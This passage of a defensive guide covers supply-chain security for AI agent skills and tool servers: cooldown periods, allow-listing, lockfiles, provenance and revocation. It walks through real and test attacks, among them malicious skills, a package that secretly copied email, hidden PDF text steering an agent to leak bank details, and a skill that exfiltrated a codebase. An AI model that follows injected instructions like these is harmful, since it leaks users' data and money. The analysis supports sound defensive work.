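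The settings below come mainly from *package managers need to cool down* (2026). The Yarn default comes from the University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely*, and the pnpm details come from Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026).

| Tool | What it delays | Length | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript packages | The user sets it | The user can exempt packages |
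| pnpm, from version 11 | JavaScript packages | One day by default | By default it installs a newer release if nothing old enough fits |
| Yarn, recent versions | JavaScript packages | Three days by default | The user can approve packages in advance |
| Dependabot | Proposed updates to a project's components | Three days by default | Security updates skip the delay |
| Snyk | Automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days | The user cannot change it |
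| VS Code | Automatic updates of editor extensions | Two hours by default | Manual updates and some trusted publishers skip it |

Waiting-period settings are easy to get wrong. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, the tools use different names and units for the same setting. npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes, so a value of 3 means three days in npm but three minutes in pnpm. According to *package manager trends*, an old copy of pnpm also ignored the setting during the compromise of Nx, a set of build tools. Version 12 of both npm and pnpm now stops with an error on an unrecognised setting. An administrator should test the delay by trying to install a package published that day.

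A waiting period also has to start at the right time. The Paperclip skills had been listed for six days when they became malicious, so a three-day wait counted from the first listing would have ended before there was anything to detect. Dependabot has a similar gap for GitHub Actions (reusable automation steps) because it counts from the date of the underlying code change. A change made 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. A company's registry should start the wait when it first receives the new content and restart it whenever the hash changes.

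### What waiting would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro studied how waiting periods would have affected 12 attacks in which someone stole a maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026, and these stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40. An earlier count by William Woodruff, cited in *package managers need to cool down*, also supports waiting, though less strongly. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week.

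VS Code's two-hour wait can do little, because more than half of the releases that Santos-Grueiro studied were still online after two hours.

These results apply to well-known packages that many people watch. Both counts include only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up, and Santos-Grueiro included only attacks with stolen credentials. These attackers have reason to hurry because the real maintainer may notice, while a publisher who owns the account can take more time.

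The same waits give more mixed results when applied to the cases in this section. Snyk's advisory *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) is dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. The skills on skills.sh stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious.

| Waiting period | PyPI packages, detected within 2 hours | postmark-mcp, disclosed after 9 days | skills.sh, removed after 22 days |
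|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Outlasts detection | Ends 8 days too early | Ends 21 days too early |
| 3 days | Outlasts detection | Ends 6 days too early | Ends 19 days too early |
| 7 days | Outlasts detection | Ends 2 days too early | Ends 15 days too early |
| 21 days | Outlasts detection | Outlasts disclosure | Ends 1 day too early |

On PyPI, a three-day wait would have ended almost three days after detection. On skills.sh, it would have ended on 14 July, with the malicious skills still available for another 19 days. Even Snyk's 21-day delay, the longest in the table of settings, would have been slightly too short.

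Detection also does not guarantee removal. Zenity reports that both PyPI packages recorded downloads until 26 July, 13 days after defenders detected the first one, but does not say who was downloading them. If ordinary users could still install the first package, a three-day wait alone would have let it through on 16 July. When a wait ends, the registry should therefore check the version against public malware advisories before releasing it.

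### Delayed security fixes

The most common objection to waiting periods is that they also delay good updates. If a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a three-day wait gives them three more days to use it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2015 study that linked out-of-date components with security risk. It also distinguishes deliberate delay from neglect. A project that always waits three days has a constant lag, rather than one that grows every month as it does when nobody maintains the project.

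Several tools reduce the problem by exempting security fixes from the wait. Dependabot skips the wait for security updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the publisher has withdrawn the installed version or an advisory lists that version as vulnerable. Cargo, Rust's package manager, takes a narrower approach in its experimental version. The user asks for one exact new version and Cargo records the choice, so nobody has to remember to remove an exemption later.

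An exemption from the waiting period should depend on an independent advisory about the installed version. If the publisher's own description were enough, an attacker could label any malicious release an urgent fix. Even a genuine advisory shows only that the old version is unsafe, so the reviewer still has to compare the new version with the old one before waiving the wait. Another option for many agent capabilities is to stop using them for a few days. If the invoice skill has a serious flaw, the clerk can enter invoices by hand until the reviewer has read the update.

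Checks on how a version was published can also delay fixes. pnpm has an optional rule, separate from its waiting period, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. Such evidence includes a signed record of the automated process that built the release. The rule can catch a thief who publishes by hand with a stolen password, but honest maintainers also publish by hand, particularly when they fix an older version. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages with the rule on, and 16 failed. A single security fix to the semver package caused 14 of the failures. No variant of the rule could distinguish a recent fix of this kind from an attack.

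### If everyone waits

A waiting period works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime. The argument is that if every organisation waited three days, any malware in it would go unnoticed for three days and then reach them all at once.

This would be true if victims made most of the detections, but they did not in the cases described here. A scanning service and a researcher reported the PyPI packages, Koi's software flagged the change in postmark-mcp, and Zenity was running skills through its own analysis. All of them could examine a release without waiting for customers to install it. The npm registry now also scans packages when publishers submit them, according to *package manager trends*. Victims and ordinary users find some attacks, as Andres Freund did with XZ Utils, and if everyone waited, those discoveries would come later.

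The objection is stronger for skills, because the skills.sh campaign stayed on a public trending list for three weeks. If a company waits three days for others to check an obscure skill, nobody may check it, so the company should use the time for its own checks. It could run the new version in a sandbox system such as SkillDetonate, described earlier, on the first and last days of the wait and compare the results. The second run might catch a linked page that changed in between.

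### Monitoring what has no version

A waiting period cannot help when the change happens on someone else's machine, because there is no new version to trigger the wait. The hash of the installed files doesn't change either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that in the AIR test, a hash of the skill's files would have stayed the same throughout the attack.

If a skill needs a live page rather than a saved copy, the agent should fetch the page through a gateway that compares it with the reviewed text. When the text differs, the gateway holds the page and notifies the reviewer. This will cause some false alarms, since documentation changes for ordinary reasons. A monitor that visits the page on its own schedule would interrupt the agent less, but the website's owner could show the monitor one page and the agent another.

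At each connection to a remote tool server, the host program should compare the tool descriptions with the approved ones and refuse any new or altered tool until someone has reviewed it. This catches only visible changes.

A company can look for hidden changes by comparing what it asked a tool to do with a separate system's record of the result. With postmark-mcp, the model received only confirmation that each message had been sent, but the email service recorded every recipient. A company that sent a test message through the tool each day and compared the recorded recipients with the ones it had entered would have noticed the extra address within a day. However, a query about an invented supplier reveals nothing if the server's operator merely stores it.

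### Withdrawal that reaches installed copies

Removing a capability from a registry prevents new installations but leaves existing ones running. When Koi asked the developer of postmark-mcp for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm, but existing installations kept copying email. Vercel and GitHub acted quickly on Zenity's report, but Zenity warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories, in catalogues that duplicated the listing and on users' machines. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that the skill format needs but lacks a revocation channel, a way to notify installed copies that an approval has ended.

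A skill can stay listed for months after a public warning. AIR published its report on 22 June, and Hoppe found the file for AIR's test skill still in the public collection on 23 September. Its links still led to the domain that AIR had set up for the test. AIR has no apparent reason to misuse the domain, but anyone who later gained control of it could give new instructions to every agent that still has the skill.

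Until the format has a revocation channel, an organisation can provide one through its own registry and host programs:

1. The administrator marks the capability's hash as withdrawn and records the reason.
2. Each host program fetches the list of withdrawn hashes at least every hour, and checks it before loading anything.
3. If a running agent has already loaded the capability, the host program ends the session, because the instructions are still in the model's context.
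4. The administrator searches all managed computers for the hashes of the individual files as well as the whole folder.
5. The registration record identifies the agents and data that the capability could reach, and the owner tells the people affected.

With this arrangement, a withdrawal takes effect within about an hour on every computer that can reach the registry. A host program that has been offline for longer than a set time, such as a day, should stop loading outside capabilities until it can fetch the list. The search for individual files matters because Karli had placed identical copies of the malicious setup guide in seven locations, and searching only for the hash of one skill's folder would have missed the others. The file search would still miss a copy with even one changed byte, so the administrator should also look for distinctive text.

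Deleting a skill's files may not undo the damage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes skills that change the agent's settings or the standing instruction files it reads at startup, so that the agent keeps misbehaving after the skill is gone. The administrator should restore both from a copy made before the skill was installed. Zenity advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and replacing the credentials it could reach if nobody can rule out that it ran.

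Withdrawals can also be mistaken, since scanners raise false alarms and an administrator may mark the wrong hash. The first step should therefore be a suspension, which blocks the capability everywhere but keeps a copy where agents can't reach it. The reviewer needs that copy to investigate, and can restore it if the suspension was a mistake. A suspension should also apply to only one version where possible. If version 2.4.0 of the invoice skill is malicious because someone stole Larkfield's password, version 2.3.1 may still be safe to use.

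## Comparison with allow-listing in software supply chains

Administrators restricted which programs could run on company computers long before agents could install skills. Developers have since built similar controls for packages, the ready-made components they download and use in their own software. A company can copy many of these controls into an onboarding gate almost unchanged, but some stop working when a language model interprets the approved file and decides what to do.

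### Programs on a computer

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, describe the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Whitelist" is the older word for an allow-list. Antivirus software works like a deny-list, so an allow-list can be much better at stopping new malware. A rule can match five attributes of a file:

| Attribute | What the rule lets through | Upkeep |
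|---|---|---|
| Folder (path) | Any file that someone manages to put in the folder | Low |
| File name | Any file with the same name, including a malicious one | Low |
| File size | Any file of the same length, which an attacker can match | New entry whenever the size changes |
| Publisher's signature | Everything the publisher signs, including old versions with known flaws | New entry when the publisher changes its key |
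| Hash | One exact file | New entry for every update |

Sedgewick and colleagues advise against identifying files by path, name or size alone unless strict controls limit who can change them. They consider a signature combined with a hash the most accurate option, but also a heavy burden to maintain. When a patch arrives, the administrator has to verify its signature, add its hash and remove the old hash, or computers can keep running the flawed version. A company that stores approved copies of skills also needs to remove outdated ones.

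Many agents use the weakest kind of allow-listing rule. Their host program loads every skill in a certain folder, which is in effect a path rule, and the user and often the agent can write to that folder. The rule would be much stronger if only an administrator could change the folder.

Allow-listing products usually have an audit mode, which lets everything run and logs it. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend testing a product in this mode before it blocks anything. They include installing updates in the test, because a product that administrators have to turn off for every security patch may be unsuitable. They then advise starting on a small number of computers. The same sequence suits agents, but administrators should review the logged skills that staff already use before adding them to the allow-list. Sedgewick and colleagues similarly warn that an administrator who builds a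 list of allowed programs by scanning a computer already in use could approve malware on it.

An administrator can keep an allow-list up to date with patches by naming a "trusted updater", a program whose installed files are added to the list automatically. An attacker who takes over the updater can add any file. An agent that is allowed to install its own skills has the same power as a trusted updater, even if nobody meant to give it that role, and a web page or an email can influence what it installs.

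Allow-listing also needs trained staff. Sedgewick and colleagues consider it generally infeasible on home and small-office computers, which nobody manages centrally. Many people run OpenClaw on computers like these, so they depend more on the registry's review and the host program's default settings.

Other official guidance from the period favours allow-lists. Sedgewick and colleagues cite a control from NIST's catalogue for federal agencies, under which an organisation identifies its authorised programs, refuses all others and reviews the list at set intervals. They also cite a 2013 fact sheet on allow-listing from the US National Security Agency's top ten mitigation strategies. This guidance predates agent skills, so an agency could follow the wording of the NIST control by listing a coding agent as an authorised program without listing any of the skills it loads. The agency should list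 both the agent and its skills. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, now has a separate Agentic Skills Top 10.

### Controls for packages

Suppose the company in the invoice example also runs a website where suppliers upload their invoices. Its developers use an npm package from Larkfield to read the PDFs, and that package depends on several others. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package. When the build server installs them, npm recomputes each hash and stops if one differs from the lockfile, so the build fails if someone has replaced the files behind a version number.

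A lockfile can't detect a bad first download, because its hashes come from that download. Cox and Valsorda (2019) addressed this for the Go programming language in *Proposal* with a public checksum database, which lists the hashes of all publicly available Go modules (Go's name for packages). When a developer first adds a module, the go command compares its hash with the one in the database. If an attacker has given one company an altered copy, the hashes differ and the command rejects it.

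The database is a transparent log, so its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. According to The Go Blog, the go command requests proof that a record is in the log and that nobody has tampered with it. A match shows that everyone gets the same code for that version, but that code may still be unsafe. The malicious version of postmark-mcp would have passed such a check because every user received the same code.

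Microsoft's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F)* covers how open-source code enters a company. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, adopted it in November 2022 (White and Wheeler, 2022, *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F*). The framework starts from the premise that developers obtain code in too many ways, including cloning a repository, downloading a file and pasting source code. Agent skills arrive by the same routes. Microsoft considers it nearly impossible to secure the supply chain until everyone follows one process.

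Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* arranges the framework's requirements in four levels:

1. Use package managers, keep local copies, list every component and scan for known vulnerabilities.
2. Check the integrity of each component, automate updates and prepare a plan for incidents.
3. Scan for malware, verify where components came from and make teams use a curated feed.
4. Rebuild components from source on trusted machines.

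Microsoft recommends aiming for level 3 and treats level 4 as an aspiration. A curated feed is a repository of packages that the company has checked. Its developers must use this repository instead of the public registry. For the supplier website, the build server could install Larkfield's package only from that repository. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* places hash checks at level 3, whereas the implementation guide requires them from level 2. The checks take little enough effort to adopt at level 2.

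Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a set of industry guidelines that grades the evidence about how a publisher built a package. This evidence, called provenance, records who built the package, by what process and from which source. In the current version, SLSA's *Build* defines level 0 as having no requirements. At level 1 provenance exists but is easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, which prevents tampering after the build. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that developers control. To alter the package during a level 3 build, an attacker would have to exploit a difficult flaw in the service. (Bhardwaj's trust scale for skills follows an older edition of SLSA that had four levels.)

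If Larkfield's package has level 3 provenance, the company can be confident that it came from Larkfield's official source code. That code may still be carelessly written or malicious, as SLSA acknowledges. The level doesn't cover the package's dependencies either. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that if every dependency had to reach the same level first, work would have to begin at the far end of the supply chain, where the risk is lowest.

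Trusted publishing protects the step between the build and the registry. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may release the package, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived credential for each release. The maintainer then does not need to keep a publishing token on a laptop, where it could be stolen. The npm and PyPI registries both offer this. Maintainers also have to delete their old tokens, and anyone who takes over the repository may still be able to publish.

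### Larkfield's package and skill in the same company

If the company adopts both Larkfield's package and the invoice skill, their onboarding starts the same way. A reviewer confirms that Larkfield controls the npm account and the web domain, copies both items into internal storage, scans them and records their hashes. The company can also add its own signature to the publisher's, which Sedgewick and colleagues call cross-signing.

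The package and the skill differ in use. The website calls one function in the package and gets back the text of a PDF. The skill's instructions enter a model's context, where they can affect every later tool call the agent makes. If a researcher later reports a flaw in the package, the security team can find the website by searching lockfiles. To find every copy of the skill, the team also has to search staff computers, unless host programs report what they load.

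| Control | Package | Skill or tool server | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and owner | Registry account that holds the name | GitHub account or web domain | Some marketplaces do not authenticate publishers |
| Exact content | Lockfile with hashes | Hash of the skill's folder or the server's files | The skill format does not tie approval to a hash |
| Same content for everyone | Go's checksum database | A public log of skill hashes | The skill format does not provide for one |
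| Approved source | Curated repository | The company's own registry | Some host programs accept any repository address |
| Origin | SLSA provenance and trusted publishing | Publisher's signature and repository revision | Many registries do not require a signature |
| Dependencies | One lockfile covers them all | A lockfile for each package manager the skill uses | Approval of the skill does not cover what it fetches |
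| Permissions | Those of the program that uses the package | Those of the agent | Some host programs ignore the permissions a skill declares |
| Withdrawal | Public advisory and a search of lockfiles | List of withdrawn hashes | The skill format has no revocation channel |

Ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps in the last column, and a few companies and researchers have already started. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, which keeps a lockfile of hashes for tool-server configurations. SkillFortify adds dependencies and trust scores to a lockfile for skills.

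### What a skill installs for itself

A single skill can fetch components with npm, Python's pip and Homebrew, a package manager for Macs. Each package manager has its own rules for versions and for code that runs during installation. A reviewer who approves the skill's folder therefore approves the request to install these components without necessarily seeing what they contain.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how the security company SafeDep demonstrated the problem in January 2026. A script in a skill named a Python package without fixing its version. During review, that package could be harmless or not yet exist. If its owner later released a malicious version, the tool that ran the script would install it automatically, with no change to the skill's files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that pinned versions and lockfiles would prevent this attack with almost no effort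 from skill authors.

A model that helps write a skill may invent a plausible package name, which an attacker can later register. Checking that every named package exists catches the mistake only if nobody has registered the name yet, so the reviewer should also check who publishes each package.

The company can enforce these decisions by directing every package manager on the agent's computer to its curated repository and blocking network access to public registries. These controls apply whichever package manager the skill uses. For the invoice skill, the reviewer could also install the one PDF library in advance, so the skill never needs to install anything.

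### Fixed text, variable behaviour

A reviewer can usually work out what ordinary code will do from its source, although it can behave differently on different computers. A skill's effect, however, depends on how a model interprets its text, on the user's request and on whatever else is in the context. A new model version can follow the instructions differently even though the skill's hash is unchanged, so approving a skill is like approving a package's source code while its interpreter keeps changing.

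Databases once had a similar problem. If a program pasted a customer's name into a database command, a malicious "name" could change what the command did. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that skills have no equivalent separation. The author's instructions and the data the skill reads both reach the model as ordinary text.

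Host programs also differ in how they treat the optional field in SKILL.md that lists the tools a skill may use. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool calls, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't read it. A reviewer who relies on that field to approve a skill has to record which host program the approval covers.

Software packages inherit access too. An npm package runs with all the rights of the program that uses it, so Larkfield's package can read whatever the supplier website can read. But a website has a fixed job, so its developers can run it with few rights. People give a personal agent access to their files, email and command line because they don't know in advance what they will ask it to do. The same approval mistake can therefore expose much more with an agent than with a website.

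A company that uses a remote tool server has no file to hash. A public log of tool descriptions, modelled on Go's checksum database, could still reveal that an operator was showing one customer different descriptions from everyone else.

A developer names a software package in a file, and the build uses that package every time. An agent chooses among its approved skills as it works and may choose a different one the next time, so an allow-list only limits its options. If two approved skills can both prepare payments, the administrator should give the agent only one of them.

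### Approved capabilities in combination

Approval usually covers one capability at a time, but an agent can use several in the same task. Suppose the company adds an approved email skill to the accounts agent. The agent's invoice skill can read bank details but cannot send messages, and the email skill has no access to invoices by itself. When both are loaded, hidden text in a supplier's PDF could make the agent email the bank details to an outsider, even though the reviewer judged each skill correctly.

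Packages can also interact badly, but a developer normally writes and tests the code that connects them, whereas an agent connects capabilities during the task. Nobody can test every combination in advance, since 40 approved capabilities form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

An administrator can more easily label each capability by whether it reads confidential data, takes in text from outsiders or can send information out. An agent whose capabilities cover all three is dangerous, and the registration record already contains most of the facts needed to identify it. The company could give email to a different agent, or use a rule like Google Cloud's, which blocks skills that send messages once outside text is in the conversation.

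Harm can also pass from one agent to another. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how an agent with a malicious skill could put instructions in its messages to other agents, which might follow them even if they don't have the skill installed. The paper lists no documented case involving skills. An agent that receives such messages should treat them as outside text, like a supplier's PDF, and keep its own permissions regardless of the sender's.

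### Misuse of approved programs

An application allow-list decides which programs may start, but has much less control over what they do once running. An attacker who cannot run new malware may instead use a program that the list already permits. System administration tools are useful for this because they are designed to copy files, change settings and run commands. A rule that accepts everything from a trusted publisher makes the problem worse. CyberDefenders' *Application whitelisting*, a training company's glossary entry, notes that misused signed tools pass such rules.

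Scripts are a common example. The approved program is the interpreter, which reads a script and carries it out. If the allow-list covers only programs, approving the interpreter approves every script it is given. Sedgewick and colleagues report that most products can monitor at least some other kinds of file, such as libraries and scripts. Some can permit or block individual scripts, while others can only block a whole scripting language. Most products also check files in storage and don't detect an attacker's changes to a program in memory.

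An agent resembles a script interpreter, except that it takes instructions in ordinary language. A company that allow-lists the host program but not its skills has approved the interpreter without checking the scripts. Even when the skills are also listed, the agent can take instructions from an email or a web page. The shell tool causes the most trouble, because an agent that may use it can run almost any program on the computer. For the invoice skill, the reviewer permitted one bundled script instead of the shell, which leaves much less to misuse.

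*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a test attack that needed no unusual tools. In February 2026 the security research group Mitiga Labs published a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing utility. After only four interactions with the user, it had read a developer's whole codebase and sent it to an outside server. Reading project files is a normal part of an agent's work, and the audit log was empty. A record kept outside the agent, such as a network gateway's log, would have shown the transfer. A rule that let the agent contact only approved addresses would have prevented it.

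Settings files need control as well, and the NIST guide lists configuration files among the components an allow-list can cover. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports two flaws in Claude Code that let a settings file in a malicious repository run commands before the user was asked whether to trust the repository, or redirect the agent's traffic, including its login token, to another server. Anthropic fixed the flaws in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. An administrator can guard against similar flaws by keeping security settings in a managed file that a repository cannot override.

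Administrators usually respond to misused programs by adding narrower rules on top of the allow-list. They remove tools that ordinary staff don't need, block known dangerous ones and limit who may run the rest. The same restrictions can apply to an agent's tools.

### Package controls or limits at run time

Some people argue that agent platforms mainly need to catch up with package registries, and the record supports much of this. Package users faced look-alike names, abandoned accounts, updates that nobody compared with earlier versions, and approvals tied to a name before agent users did, and remedies exist. Bhardwaj describes the supply chain for skills as repeating the trust problems of npm and PyPI, with greater damage because agents have broad privileges. The extra checking need not be slow, since SkillFortify resolved the dependencies in test graphs of 1,000 items in a median of 27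 milliseconds.

Metere takes the contrary view that approving content cannot be the main protection when a model interprets that content, and would restrict even a signed skill until someone has verified its behaviour. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces the worst threats to three causes: instructions and data are not separated, a single approval remains in force, and nothing requires declared permissions to be enforced. It concludes that incremental fixes alone cannot remove these threats, although it recommends many, including verified publishers and lockfiles.

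In Bhardwaj's tests, SkillFortify, which only analyses files, raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 540 skills. Its F1 score of 96.15% implies that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones. But its more advanced analysis, which traces how information flows, found nothing that pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in the abstract but still claims in the introduction that combining the two methods finds attacks that patterns alone cannot. Content checks that depend on known patterns will be worse at detecting harmful instructions written in new words.

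Documented cases are a better test of the two positions:

| Case | Package-style control | Limit at run time |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc's fake helper program | Curated registry, if reviewers check the installation steps | Application allow-list that blocks the helper |
| Harmful update to postmark-mcp | Pinned version and a comparison before updating | Rule on who may receive email |
| SafeDep's changing dependency | Lockfile | No downloads while the skill runs |
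| AIR's changing web page | A hash of the skill does not help; a saved copy of the page does | Access to approved addresses only |
| Mitiga's theft of a codebase | Review, if the reviewer notices the transfer | Access to approved addresses only |

The package controls work most reliably in the postmark-mcp and SafeDep cases, where something changed after approval and software could detect the change. They depend on a reviewer's judgement in cases where the skill was harmful from the start. A run-time limit could have helped in all five cases, but only if it was narrow enough, which some tasks don't allow. An email agent that writes to new customers every day can't have a fixed list of recipients, and a skill that installs software needs to download something. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* also notes that a tight sandbox doesn't suit skills whose real work needs broad access to files or the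 network.

Strict limits can also reduce a platform's adoption. In ChatGPT Plugins, OpenAI's earlier system for extending its chatbot, OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it. A plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest, and its code ran on its provider's servers. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* links the system's low adoption to the programming skill that plugin authors needed and to the narrow range of things a plugin could do.

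A company can start with package controls because they are cheap and its developers probably use some already. Run-time limits should come first for any agent that handles money or secrets, or that reads text from outsiders, because a mistake in review would do the most harm there. Someone still has to review the content to set those limits. For example, the accounts agent's reviewer had to read the bundled script to know that it needed only the files it was given.
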